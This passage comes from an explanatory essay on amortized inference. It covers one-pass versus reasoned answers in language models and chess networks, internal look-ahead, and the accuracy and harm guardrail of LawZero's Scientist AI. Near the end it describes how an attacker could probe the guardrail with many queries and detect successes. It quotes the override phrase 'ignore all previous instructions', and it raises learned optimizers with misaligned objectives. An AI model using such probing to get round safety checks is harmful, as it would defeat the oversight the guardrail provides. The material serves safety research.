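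Mistakes in the simulator are easier to catch when they make the data look strange. When Dax and colleagues ran DINGO on a recording with a glitch but no gravitational wave, the efficiency fell to about 0.001%. It was about 0.01% on data they had deliberately altered to mislead the network. High efficiency shows that the network agrees with the model, and low efficiency is often a sign that something is wrong with one of them.

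### Comparing theories that nobody listed in advance

Networks can also help compare theories if the theories are fixed. The average of DINGO's importance weights estimates the marginal likelihood, which Bayes's rule needs for such comparisons. For the event GW190521, the estimate was 2.3 times higher under the waveform model SEOBNRv4PHM than under IMRPhenomXPHM. Dax and colleagues could train networks for each waveform model once and reuse them on many events.

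Scientists looking for a new mechanism don't have such a list. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches for the equations behind a chemical reaction, the body's response to glucose or the firing of a neuron. A language model proposes candidate equations. The system calculates how well each explains the results so far, then chooses the next experiment to distinguish between the leading candidates. If even the best candidate predicts badly, the language model proposes more.

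The system compares the candidates mostly by estimating their marginal likelihoods with sequential Monte Carlo. It doesn't use a trained network for this step. If a candidate has hidden random states, as the neuron models do, a second sequential Monte Carlo procedure estimates the likelihood for each set of parameters. The Bayesian Information Criterion is an option that needs less computation, but it can be far off when the data don't identify individual parameters.

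Amortization would make little sense here, because a network must be trained on simulations from every candidate, and most candidates don't exist until the search is under way. Each candidate would also be used too rarely to justify the training time. In the tests by Li and colleagues, training took as long as running the conventional sampler on roughly 12 to 110 datasets. Murphy's system has at most 25 experiments per problem, which together form one growing dataset, and it may drop a candidate after a few rounds.

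Careful computation can't make up for a poor list of candidate laws. In one chemistry problem, the true reaction rate was proportional to a power of the concentration. After 15 experiments, Murphy's system favored a law in which the rate levels off at high concentrations. Its prediction error was more than twice the limit for passing, while a simpler baseline passed. On a more complicated reaction with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, Murphy's system passed and the baseline failed by a wide margin.

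## How far do language models and chess networks get without working step by step?

Physicists can check a network's posterior for a black hole merger because they have a formula for the likelihood. Most questions in plain language have no such formula, for example whether a drug will reduce the activity of a particular gene. The nearest substitute is to put the same question to a language model twice, once with room to write out its reasoning and once with an instruction to answer at once, and to compare the results:

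loss from answering at once = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy without it

A language model runs one forward pass for each token it writes, so a one-token answer is amortized. A page of reasoning takes hundreds of passes, and each pass can use the text written in earlier ones.

A small loss in accuracy from skipping the reasoning doesn't prove that the immediate answer is close to the posterior, because the answer with reasoning may be wrong in the same way. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on sources that contained impossible statistics. With reasoning on or off, every model relied on these sources almost exactly as much as on sources with valid statistics. Accuracy also doesn't measure the probability the model assigns to its answer. In the clinic example, posteriors of 51% and 86% both lead to the answer "influenza".

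The immediate answer may also result from many steps inside the network. Recurrent networks feed their own output back in. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) explains that any such network that runs for a limited number of steps has an equivalent without loops, with a separate set of layers for each step. A pass through dozens of layers can therefore carry out dozens of steps of an algorithm. The drop in performance when a model answers immediately measures only how much written steps add to the computation its layers already do.

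### Which questions gain from written reasoning?

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of scores with and without written reasoning, or "chain of thought", from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks with symbols and algorithms, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

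They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Writing out the steps helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and handing the model's plan to an ordinary solver program worked even better. This makes sense if the main limit is how many consecutive steps fit into one pass.

In 2024, most models reasoned because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason, and users can often turn the reasoning on or off without changing the model. For mathematics and science, the table uses results from *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025). *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tested models on classifying astronomical events, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested them on predicting which research ideas would work better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) covers predicting individuals' survey answers,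 and *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers operations on characters, such as finding the longest string.

| Task | Model | Change in accuracy with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | a distilled DeepSeek-R1 | +13.0 points |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | a distilled DeepSeek-R1 | +15.2 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | a distilled DeepSeek-R1 | +6.6 |
| Astronomical events | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-397B | +7 to +12 |
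| Research ideas | Qwen3 | about +5 |
| Survey answers | Qwen 3, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 | at most 2 either way |
| Operations on characters | Qwen3.6-27B | −8.0 |

Mathematics still gains the most, but the astronomy result doesn't fit the pattern of 2024, because classifying an event involves little algebra. *AstroAlertBench* reports that, among models able to use reasoning, larger models gained more from it. Reasoning barely changed the survey predictions, although it made them 3 to 21 times slower. Only some models show the loss on characters. Reasoning made no difference for Gemma4-31B, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that always reasons found the longest string 99.8% of the time.

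*Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, with 72 domains in which reasoning brings little or no benefit. Simple factual and general knowledge questions are typical examples, because further steps can't supply a fact that is missing from the model's weights.

The figures for mathematics probably understate the loss, because models often keep reasoning after the user has switched it off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B solved 63% of a set of competition problems with reasoning on and 24% with it off. With reasoning off, the model still wrote 4,062 tokens per problem, compared with 11,394 with it on, so one-pass answers would presumably score below 24%.

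How much written reasoning helps also depends on the information in the prompt. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), reasoning raised accuracy by 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for a Hunyuan model when the prompt contained only the question. Misleading information in the prompt removed most or all of this gain. With two misleading passages, the two models' accuracy in reasoning mode fell by 19 and 21 points.

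### Can an immediate answer be a good probability?

Calibration matters as well as accuracy when a predictor reports probabilities. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested language models for both in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using 6,000 biological hypotheses with known outcomes. A typical hypothesis states that a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in a given cancer cell line. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true, so always answering 50% gives a *Brier score* (the average squared error) of 0.25.

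GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not score significantly better than that, even with a high reasoning budget. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they assigned the higher probability to the true one about 74% and 75% of the time, respectively, but their probabilities were generally too low. Telling models to assume that half of the hypotheses were true improved calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

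Igoe and colleagues then trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the actual outcomes of 96,000 other hypotheses. One version reasoned before giving a probability, another gave it immediately, and a third replaced the text output with a single number. Before training, Qwen3 did better with reasoning than without. After training, the reasoning version did very slightly worse than the immediate one. Both versions' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average. The version with a numerical output was less well calibrated, with an average difference of about 7 points, but it had the best Brier score (0.177) and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time.

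Forecasts of research success show the same pattern. On a separate test set, Qwen3 without extra training scored 2.7% when it answered directly and 20.1% with reasoning. After training, the direct version scored 63.4% and four versions trained to reason scored between 56.5% and 67.5%, so the advantage of reasoning fell from about 17 points to at most about 4.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) also provides weaker evidence. The reasoning model o1 had a Brier score of 0.216 on forecasting questions, and Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary language model, had 0.218. These models differ in much more than reasoning, so the near tie could have other causes.

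These results suggest that much of what written reasoning adds to a forecast can be trained into a model's weights, given enough examples of the right kind. They don't show that the trained answers are close to the posterior, because a model can be well calibrated while ignoring the evidence. The Brier score can't tell us whether they are close either, because nobody knows what score the exact posterior would get.

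The training was also narrow. When Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept 26% to 70% of its performance. Calibration carried over, but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. They suggest that calibration may have carried over because of the artificial half-and-half split. One would expect the ranking ability not to carry over if it relies on stored knowledge about particular genes and drugs.

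Some uses of these probabilities still needed explicit calculation. In another test, the system had to choose which of 16 experiments to look at first. Models prompted to choose, including the trained one, gained at most 0.062 bits of information about the hypothesis, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. The trained model gained 0.155 bits when a program used its probabilities to calculate how informative each experiment would be, which takes five model calls per experiment, or 80 in all.

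### Do language models update like a Bayesian?

Another way to test a predictor without knowing the posterior is to check whether its answers fit together as Bayes's rule requires. For example, imagining another patient's result should leave the forecast unchanged on average. In the drug example, the posterior after 20 patients was Beta(9, 21), which gives the next patient a 30% chance of recovery. If that patient recovers, the estimate for the one after rises to 10/31, or 32.3%. Otherwise it falls to 9/31, or 29.0%. Weighted by how likely each case is, the two estimates average 0.3 × 32.3% + 0.7 × 29.0% = 30%.

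This is the *martingale property*. For data whose order doesn't matter, every Bayesian predictor satisfies

p( Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ ) = p( Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ )

for all n and k, where the Z's are successive observations. A predictor that violates it changes its forecasts by reading data it has made up.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave language models a list of observations, had them continue the list many times, and checked whether the continuations drifted. With 50 coin tosses and continuations of 25, most models behaved much like a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common when the continuations were 100 tosses long. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed this check. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about patients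 with a symptom and a disease.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This counts less against one-pass answers, because errors accumulate over a long continuation. A model that errs on 1% of steps makes at least one error in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. Passing the test would not prove much either, because a model that always gives heads a 50% chance would pass without learning anything from the tosses.

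Igoe and colleagues tested the size of updates directly by revealing the experimental results one at a time and comparing each change in the log odds with the change the outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means the model overreacts. The table shows what the slopes imply for a model that raises a probability from 50% to 91% after one result.

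| Model | Slope | Justified probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, immediate answer, before training | 0.13 | 57% |
| Numerical output, after training | 0.41 | 72% |
| Immediate answer, after training | 0.89 | 89% |

The model with the best Brier score was therefore far from the best at updating. It also gave the most weight to the results that came first, though their order should not matter. Reasoning reduced this bias slightly, both before and after training.

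Qwen3's improvement came from training on outcomes. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models to imitate the predictions of an exact Bayesian program.

Small networks trained from scratch on problems with known posteriors come much closer to Bayes's rule. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained small transformers on two such problems, one of which was a hidden Markov model, like the weather example. On sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, the uncertainty in the network's predictions matched the exact value almost perfectly. The error grew gradually on sequences of 30 and 50. Successive layers made the posterior more precise. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), reports that transformers could combine evidence, carry a posterior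 forward through a changing process and look up hypotheses by content, while the LSTM, an older recurrent design, could only add up evidence about something fixed.

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that trained transformers matched exact posteriors to within three decimal places on graphical models absent from training. This result supports a much weaker claim than the paper's title. Small networks can learn exact inference when every training example comes from one family of models, but a language model's training text comes from many different processes, and training on it does not specifically reward exact updating on coin tosses. Prystawski and colleagues showed that it also matters whether related facts appear together in the training text.

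### How often do people ask for more reasoning?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced a program that decides how much reasoning each question gets. According to Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*, easier questions go to faster models and harder ones get more time. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

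Before the launch, people had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, and few did, which partly explains the earlier figures. The later figures partly reflect OpenAI's settings. Willison also records that the automatic switch failed for part of the first day, and that OpenAI then adjusted when it switches to more reasoning. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that users could soon choose manually again between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", with a limit of 3,000 "Thinking" messages a week. Dataconomy (2025) adds that Altman gave the figures to explain why OpenAI was raising such limits. He expected the use of reasoning to grow greatly, so the 2025 numbers are a poor guide to current use.

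The figures also count users, not questions. A user who got one reasoned answer in twenty is still included in the 7%, so the share of questions answered with reasoning could be much smaller.

None of these results show how many questions needed reasoning to be answered correctly. Tests that compare answers to the same questions with and without reasoning come closer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) used language models to judge answers, with reasoning on and off. On ordinary chat, both modes were right in 93.4% of cases, so reasoning could have corrected at most 6.6%. On a harder set of chats, there were 22.5% of cases where only the reasoning mode was right. On reasoning problems, only the reasoning mode was right in 16.6% of cases, and only the immediate answer was right in 1.7%. Estimating the share of real questions that need reasoning would also require knowing how many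 real questions resemble each category.

### Chess without search

Chess is the clearest large-scale test of one-pass answers, because strong programs can supply nearly correct answers for any position by searching through possible moves and replies. Memorizing positions can't replace this search, since almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had the chess program Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million games. This produced 15 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the system runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of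 winning, without exploring the opponent's replies.

In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% against them. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, but its ratings can't be compared with those from games against people.

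| Program | Searches? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, full program | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, full program | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for training | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

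Leela with and without search is the chess equivalent of a language model with reasoning on and off. The 566-point difference means the network alone should score about 4% against the full program. The transformer should score about 9% against the version of Stockfish used to train it. The gap looks much smaller on puzzles, but a game requires dozens of good moves in a row. A player who makes a losing mistake on 1% of moves will make at least one in about a third of 40-move games.

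Ruoss and colleagues describe three weaknesses. The network receives only the current position, so it can't tell when a repeated position is about to end the game in a draw. In won positions it sometimes fails to make progress, because several moves have a predicted win chance near 100% and nothing favours the quickest win. It also makes occasional tactical mistakes. The first two weaknesses come from its training data, and only the third is clearly a limit of its one-pass evaluations. For the games on Lichess, they worked around the first two, in part by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in overwhelmingly won positions, so the rating of 2895 includes a little help from search.

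More layers helped only up to a point. With the total number of parameters fixed, smaller networks solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Unfamiliar positions were a bigger problem. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the 270-million-parameter network falls from grandmaster strength to closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The pieces move the same way, so the drop is another example of accuracy depending on the mix of queries in training.

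Without search, newer networks play better than older ones, but adding search still makes them stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a recent Leela network that reaches grandmaster level without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network design suited to the geometry of the board added over 100 Elo points to the full Leela program, which uses search and later beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

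### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A chess network that plays without search might rely on patterns alone, or it might work out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela's 15-layer move-choosing network does work out future moves. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, then looked for traces of the player's second move (the third move, counting the opponent's reply).

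The network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board, so the researchers could replace one square's values with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in a middle layer for the square where the third move would land typically lowered the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Doing it for the most influential of the unrelated squares lowered the probability only to about 37%. The researchers also found a single connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this connection, one number among 1.5 million of its kind, cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the third move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

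Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was most likely, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Most of the puzzles involved a piece capturing on the square where the first move had landed. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that the network considers several lines of play, though how much it does so varies greatly between positions.

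The look-ahead plausibly comes from the training target. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that a related Leela network was trained to predict the share of attention that a tree search gave to each move. Imitating the results of a search apparently led the network to do a limited search within its own layers. A network can therefore answer in one pass and still look ahead internally. This bears on whether a Scientist AI might contain a search that nobody designed.

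Internal look-ahead doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's values directly to the same network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. The network's rating was 1117 after 12 layers, 1670 after 14, and 2268 after all 15. Yet in 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer gave the right move and the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

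The look-ahead was working in these positions, but later layers overrode it. They favoured quiet, safe moves, while the right move was usually a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal values away from safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Preferring safety is sensible in most positions, so training on average error would reinforce it even though it fails in rare ones. A little fresh computation would have caught most of the failures, because in 97% of these puzzles the part of the network that estimates who will win rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the chosen move.

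## Which questions would a Scientist AI be asked, and how many are easy?

LawZero was still developing the Scientist AI in July 2026, when it announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). Nobody can yet test the system as researchers test chess networks, and there are no real queries to count. But the published design shows which kinds of query it would have to answer, and we can compare each kind with the conditions under which one-pass answers come close to the posterior.

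### Fast answers, slow answers and a check before release

The Predictor's training data present direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a particular source said something. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the data include the fact that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth does so is a separate query with its own probability.

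The system can answer either query in two ways. The direct answer, called "system 1", takes one forward pass of the Predictor. For the slower answer, "system 2", a second trained model called the Explainer proposes a few statements that bear on the query. The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are and how probable the answer is in each case, and the system averages the results. With one proposed statement z, the calculation is

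P(y) = P(z) · P(y | z) + P(not z) · P(y | not z)

Suppose y is a claim in a news report and z is "the reporter checked the claim". If the Predictor assigns z a probability of 70%, and assigns y 90% when z is true and 50% when it is false, the average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. With many proposed statements, there are too many combinations to list, so the system samples some of them. For a mathematical conjecture, the proposed statement might be a sketch of a proof.

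Before releasing an answer, the system checks whether doing so is dangerous. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the chance at 55%. It then estimates the probability of a specified harm if the user receives this answer, and the probability of the same harm if the user receives no answer. The risk with the answer is 30%, which is much too high, so the user gets the output "noprediction" instead of a number.

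Under the formal rule, the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by at least a chosen threshold. If the answer raised the risk from 10% to 30%, the log odds would rise by 1.35, nearly quadrupling the odds. A rise from one in a million to four in a million is about as large on this scale.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of the Scientist AI with two separate parts. A *world model* generates theories that explain the data, and an *inference machine* answers questions by approximating the average over all these theories. The world model can also simulate training examples for the inference machine, much as physicists simulate black hole mergers to train DINGO. Only computing power then limits the supply of examples.

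They use Go to explain why the inference machine is the harder part. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. They also accept that a finite network can't give the most accurate answer to every query, and propose extra computation at run time for hard ones. The 2026 design still combines fast and slow answers. Its Predictor supplies every probability, while the Explainer only suggests what to consider.

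### What the accuracy argument assumes

The case for the Predictor's accuracy rests on Assumption 4.13 in the 2026 paper. Let Pₙ be the posterior after conditioning on a dataset of n examples, and Q_t the Predictor after t steps of training. Let λₙ be the distribution of the valid queries that the system meets in deployment. The assumption is that there is a sequence of numbers δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that

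λₙ( { (x, y) : |Q_t(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x)| > δ_t } ) → 0 as t → ∞

Both δ_t and the share of deployment queries with an error above δ_t go to zero, so the error converges to zero in probability. Since no error can exceed 1, this is equivalent to the average total variation distance over deployment queries going to zero.

Bengio and colleagues assume this convergence without proving it. They require a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, so a Predictor that reached the minimum would be right about every query. This does not establish whether, or how soon, training gets close to the minimum. The objective also weights queries by how often they occur in training, whereas the assumption concerns the queries met in use. By the M-fold bound, a low training error guarantees little if the mix of queries in use is very different from the mix in training.

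The assumption is about the system's full prediction, Q, which may include the Explainer's averaging, and not just about one-pass answers. It could therefore hold even if one-pass answers to hard queries never became accurate, as long as the system used the slower averaging for those queries.

From this assumption, Bengio and colleagues derive a property they call *epistemic caution*, which concerns answers that are more confident than the posterior. For a chosen level ρ, the Predictor fails on a query if either

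- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 but Pₙ is below 1 − ρ, or
- Q is below ρ/2 but Pₙ is above ρ.

At a level of ρ = 2%, for example, the Predictor fails if it answers less than 1% when the posterior is more than 2%. It is epistemically cautious if, for every level ρ, the share of deployment queries with such failures goes to zero as training continues.

In both kinds of failure, Q and Pₙ differ by more than ρ/2. After enough training, δ_t is smaller than ρ/2, so every failure is a query whose error exceeds δ_t. By Assumption 4.13, the share of those queries goes to zero.

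A low failure rate may guarantee very little. In the medical test described earlier, a system that always answers 0.1% fails at the 2% level only for the 1.1% of people who test positive, so it passes on 98.9% of queries while missing every case of the illness. Bengio and colleagues caution that, after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach new conditions.

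Very small risks pose a further difficulty because epistemic caution depends on differences between probabilities, while the guardrail depends on ratios. If the Predictor gives one in a million when the posterior is one in a thousand, it understates the risk a thousandfold without failing at the 2% level. The safety analysis reduces this mismatch by treating every probability below a small fixed number ε as equal to ε. The log odds are then accurate too, once errors are much smaller than ε. But if ε is one in a thousand, the guardrail does not register an increase in risk from one in a million to one in 2,000.

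### Sorting the queries

The table sorts the design's queries by whether a direct answer is likely to be close to the posterior. The entries are judgements based on the conditions in earlier sections, since nobody has tested a finished Predictor.

| Kind of query | Example | Is one pass likely to be enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled facts | The Earth orbits the Sun | Yes | The training record has already settled the answer, and the context rarely changes it. |
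| Who said what | A named website made a certain claim in 2025 | For well-known statements | Frequent records are easy to store. A statement recorded only once has to be memorized on its own. |
| Truth of a contested claim | A supplement prevents colds | Sometimes | Independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Sources that copy one another do not. |
| Forecasts | It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 | For routine events | Past frequencies give most of the answer unless the context is unusual. |
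| Effects of interventions | A drug lowers the activity of a gene | When the mechanism is familiar and direct | Long chains of causes need more steps, and records of what happened can mislead about what an action would do. |
| Comparison of new theories | One of two new models explains an experiment better | Rarely | The theories are separate peaks in the posterior, and training had no chance to store how well they fit. |
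| Proofs | A conjecture follows from given axioms | Only if the result is known or the proof is short | A long proof can need more consecutive steps than the network has layers. |
| Harm estimates | Releasing this answer leads to a poisoning | For most requests, but not the dangerous ones | Most requests are harmless, so the prior is nearly right. The exceptions are rare and may involve long chains of events. |

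Most of these categories contain both easy and hard questions. Even "who said what", which looks like the simplest category because the training data consist largely of such records, includes hard ones. People say an enormous number of things, and most statements have only one source. As with strangers' birthdays, the network has to detect which statements it has no record of and give them suitably uncertain probabilities.

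Whenever the training data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer has to include the truth of that claim among its proposed statements, and the Predictor is trained to judge it. The Predictor therefore gets a lot of training on a contested claim that thousands of sources discuss. The hard part is telling whether a hundred articles are independent evidence or all repeat one press release, because that depends on links between the sources, which the query may not mention.

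Recent tests of language models support the entry for new theories. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built an artificial science called ProteinWorld, in which a model runs experiments to find out which of several invented classes a protein belongs to. The names and probabilities are new each time, so stored knowledge doesn't help. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes's rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact posterior when a formula for it existed, and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When no formula existed, they could approximate the posterior closely by writing and running code. These are general language models, not Predictors trained towards a posterior, but the task has the features that make a one-pass answer difficult for both.

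Limited computation may also distort how much weight the system gives each theory. In the 2025 design, the inference machine helps to estimate how well each theory explains the data. Bengio and colleagues expect it to underestimate the support for theories whose predictions require a lot of computation. For large molecules, the system would therefore rely on approximate theories from chemistry instead of the equations of quantum physics. The researchers consider this useful because human scientists do the same. It makes more queries easy, but partly by replacing the ideal posterior with one that gives more weight to theories that are easier to compute. A new theory that is correct but hard to compute would be at a disadvantage.

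### How many are easy?

The answer depends on whether we count questions from users or queries to the Predictor. If the guardrail is on, each user's question leads to at least three queries, one for the question itself and two to estimate harm. At least two thirds of the Predictor's direct work would then be estimating harm, whatever people ask about. If the system uses the Explainer, each answer takes more queries about the proposed statements and about the answer conditional on each combination of them.

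The mix of easy and hard questions would also depend on the system's job. Bengio and colleagues name three main uses for a Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking the actions that other AI systems propose, and assisting research on safer advanced AI. A guardrail for an AI agent might check thousands of steps, such as opening a file or running a test, nearly all of them easy. A scientist is more likely to ask which of several theories is right, or which experiment would best distinguish them. To choose an experiment, the system has to consider several theories and several outcomes for each. The 2025 paper proposes training another network to estimate how informative an experiment would be, so that even this calculation would take only one pass.

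The figures from earlier sections are rough proxies for the share of a Scientist AI's questions that would be easy. About 30% of web searches were new, but a new question may still be easy for a network that has learned the right pattern. Written reasoning could have corrected at most 6.6% of judgements about ordinary chats, and the limit was higher on a harder set. But judging which response is better differs from estimating how probable a statement is. The checks on scientific datasets each used a single statistical model.

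The topics people bring to general chatbots are also a poor guide to what they would ask a Scientist AI. Many people ask chatbots to write an email or a program, which can't be answered with a probability. People using a system that gives only probabilities would presumably ask more questions about future events and disputed claims.

These proxies make it plausible that most everyday queries would be easy and that a scientist's queries would be much harder on average. A specific figure for the share of easy queries, such as 95%, would be a guess.

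Even an accurate count of easy queries would leave out how much harm each mistake causes. Suppose 95% of queries are easy and lead to a wrong decision 0.1% of the time, and each mistake causes one unit of harm. The other 5% are hard and lead to a wrong decision 10% of the time, and each mistake causes ten units. Averaged over all queries, the easy ones contribute 0.00095 units of harm per query and the hard ones contribute 0.05, so the hard 5% cause 98% of the harm.

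Small mistakes can also add up over many answers. If each of 1,000 released answers raises the log odds of a harmful event by 0.001, and the effects simply add, the odds become about 2.7 times as high. Bengio and colleagues point out that limits on individual answers don't automatically bound the risk of the whole sequence, and they leave it to a concrete design to connect the two.

Malicious users make the frequency of hard queries even less informative. If one query in 10,000 gets a dangerously wrong harm estimate, someone who asks ten ordinary questions a day would get one about every three years. An attacker who tries 10,000 different queries would have a 63% chance of getting at least one, and could do better by varying the queries that come closest to succeeding. The attacker can also tell when an attempt got through, because the guardrail returns a number instead of "noprediction".

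The design does protect against some familiar attacks. LawZero explains that the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words, not as an instruction. But an attacker could still ask a well-formed question that the Predictor gets wrong. The 2026 paper's guarantees don't cover adversarial queries. The 2025 paper suggests detecting and rejecting such queries, or generating explanations and new examples at run time to correct the Predictor's errors on them.

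Training can improve harm estimates only if the training mix includes enough of them. Bengio and colleagues require safety queries to make up at least a fixed share of the training weight, but they don't give a figure. If that share were 1% and harm estimates made up two thirds of queries in use, M would be at least 67. An average training error of 0.005 would then guarantee only that the average error in use is at most 0.33, and a larger M would make that limit higher. Giving harm estimates more weight lowers M, but the rare dangerous requests among them need extra weight too.

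### Does an easy mix remove the reward for internal search?

Training on mostly easy queries may still reward internal search, even though learned patterns reduce the need for it. Training responds to the errors that remain, and most of those may come from the hard queries.

Suppose 95% of queries have an error of 0.01 nats and the other 5% have an error of 1 nat. The average is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0095 + 0.05 = 0.0595 nats

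The hard queries account for 84% of this remaining loss. Making the easy answers perfect would reduce the total by 16%, while halving the error on the hard ones would reduce it by 42%. With these error sizes, the hard queries account for more than half of the loss whenever they are more than about 1% of the mix.

Whether search is the best way to reduce that loss depends on how many kinds of hard query there are. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, illustrates this with the toy model described at the start, in which each of N kinds of task gets (P − f(x))/N + x.

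To illustrate how the balance shifts, suppose the training total P is 10,000 and an amount x of search uses f(x) = x² of the budget. The best x is then N/2, unless that would use more than the whole budget.

| Kinds of task | Optimization per task without search | With the best amount of search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 997.5 stored + 5 from search = 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 75 stored + 50 from search = 125 |
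| 1,000 | 10 | 0 stored + 100 from search = 100 |

Search hardly helps when there are ten kinds of task, but with 1,000 kinds, training works best when all resources go to search. The same search procedure serves every task, whereas dividing the resources among separate stored rules would leave very little for each.

For the Predictor, the model suggests that the variety of hard queries matters more than their share of traffic. Even if 95% of queries were easy, the rest could include thousands of kinds of hard query, such as requests for new proofs or new theories. Each kind might be too rare for the network to learn separately, like the rare biographies in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, but a general search procedure would improve the answers to all of them at once.

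The toy model weights every task equally and leaves out the limited depth of a forward pass, so we can't use it to estimate how much search to expect. Limited depth makes search harder but doesn't rule it out, since Leela's chess network learned to look ahead within 15 layers.

A mix of mostly easy questions is therefore weak evidence that the Predictor would contain no search. It would substantially reduce the pressure to learn search only if the hard questions were very rare, if search could improve their answers only slightly with the computation available, or if they were similar enough for stored patterns to handle.

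### LawZero's reply about inner optimizers

Search inside the network isn't necessarily dangerous. A Predictor could search for a proof and report its probability honestly, just as a chess network can look ahead without having goals outside the game. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns about learned optimizers whose objectives differ from the one used in training.

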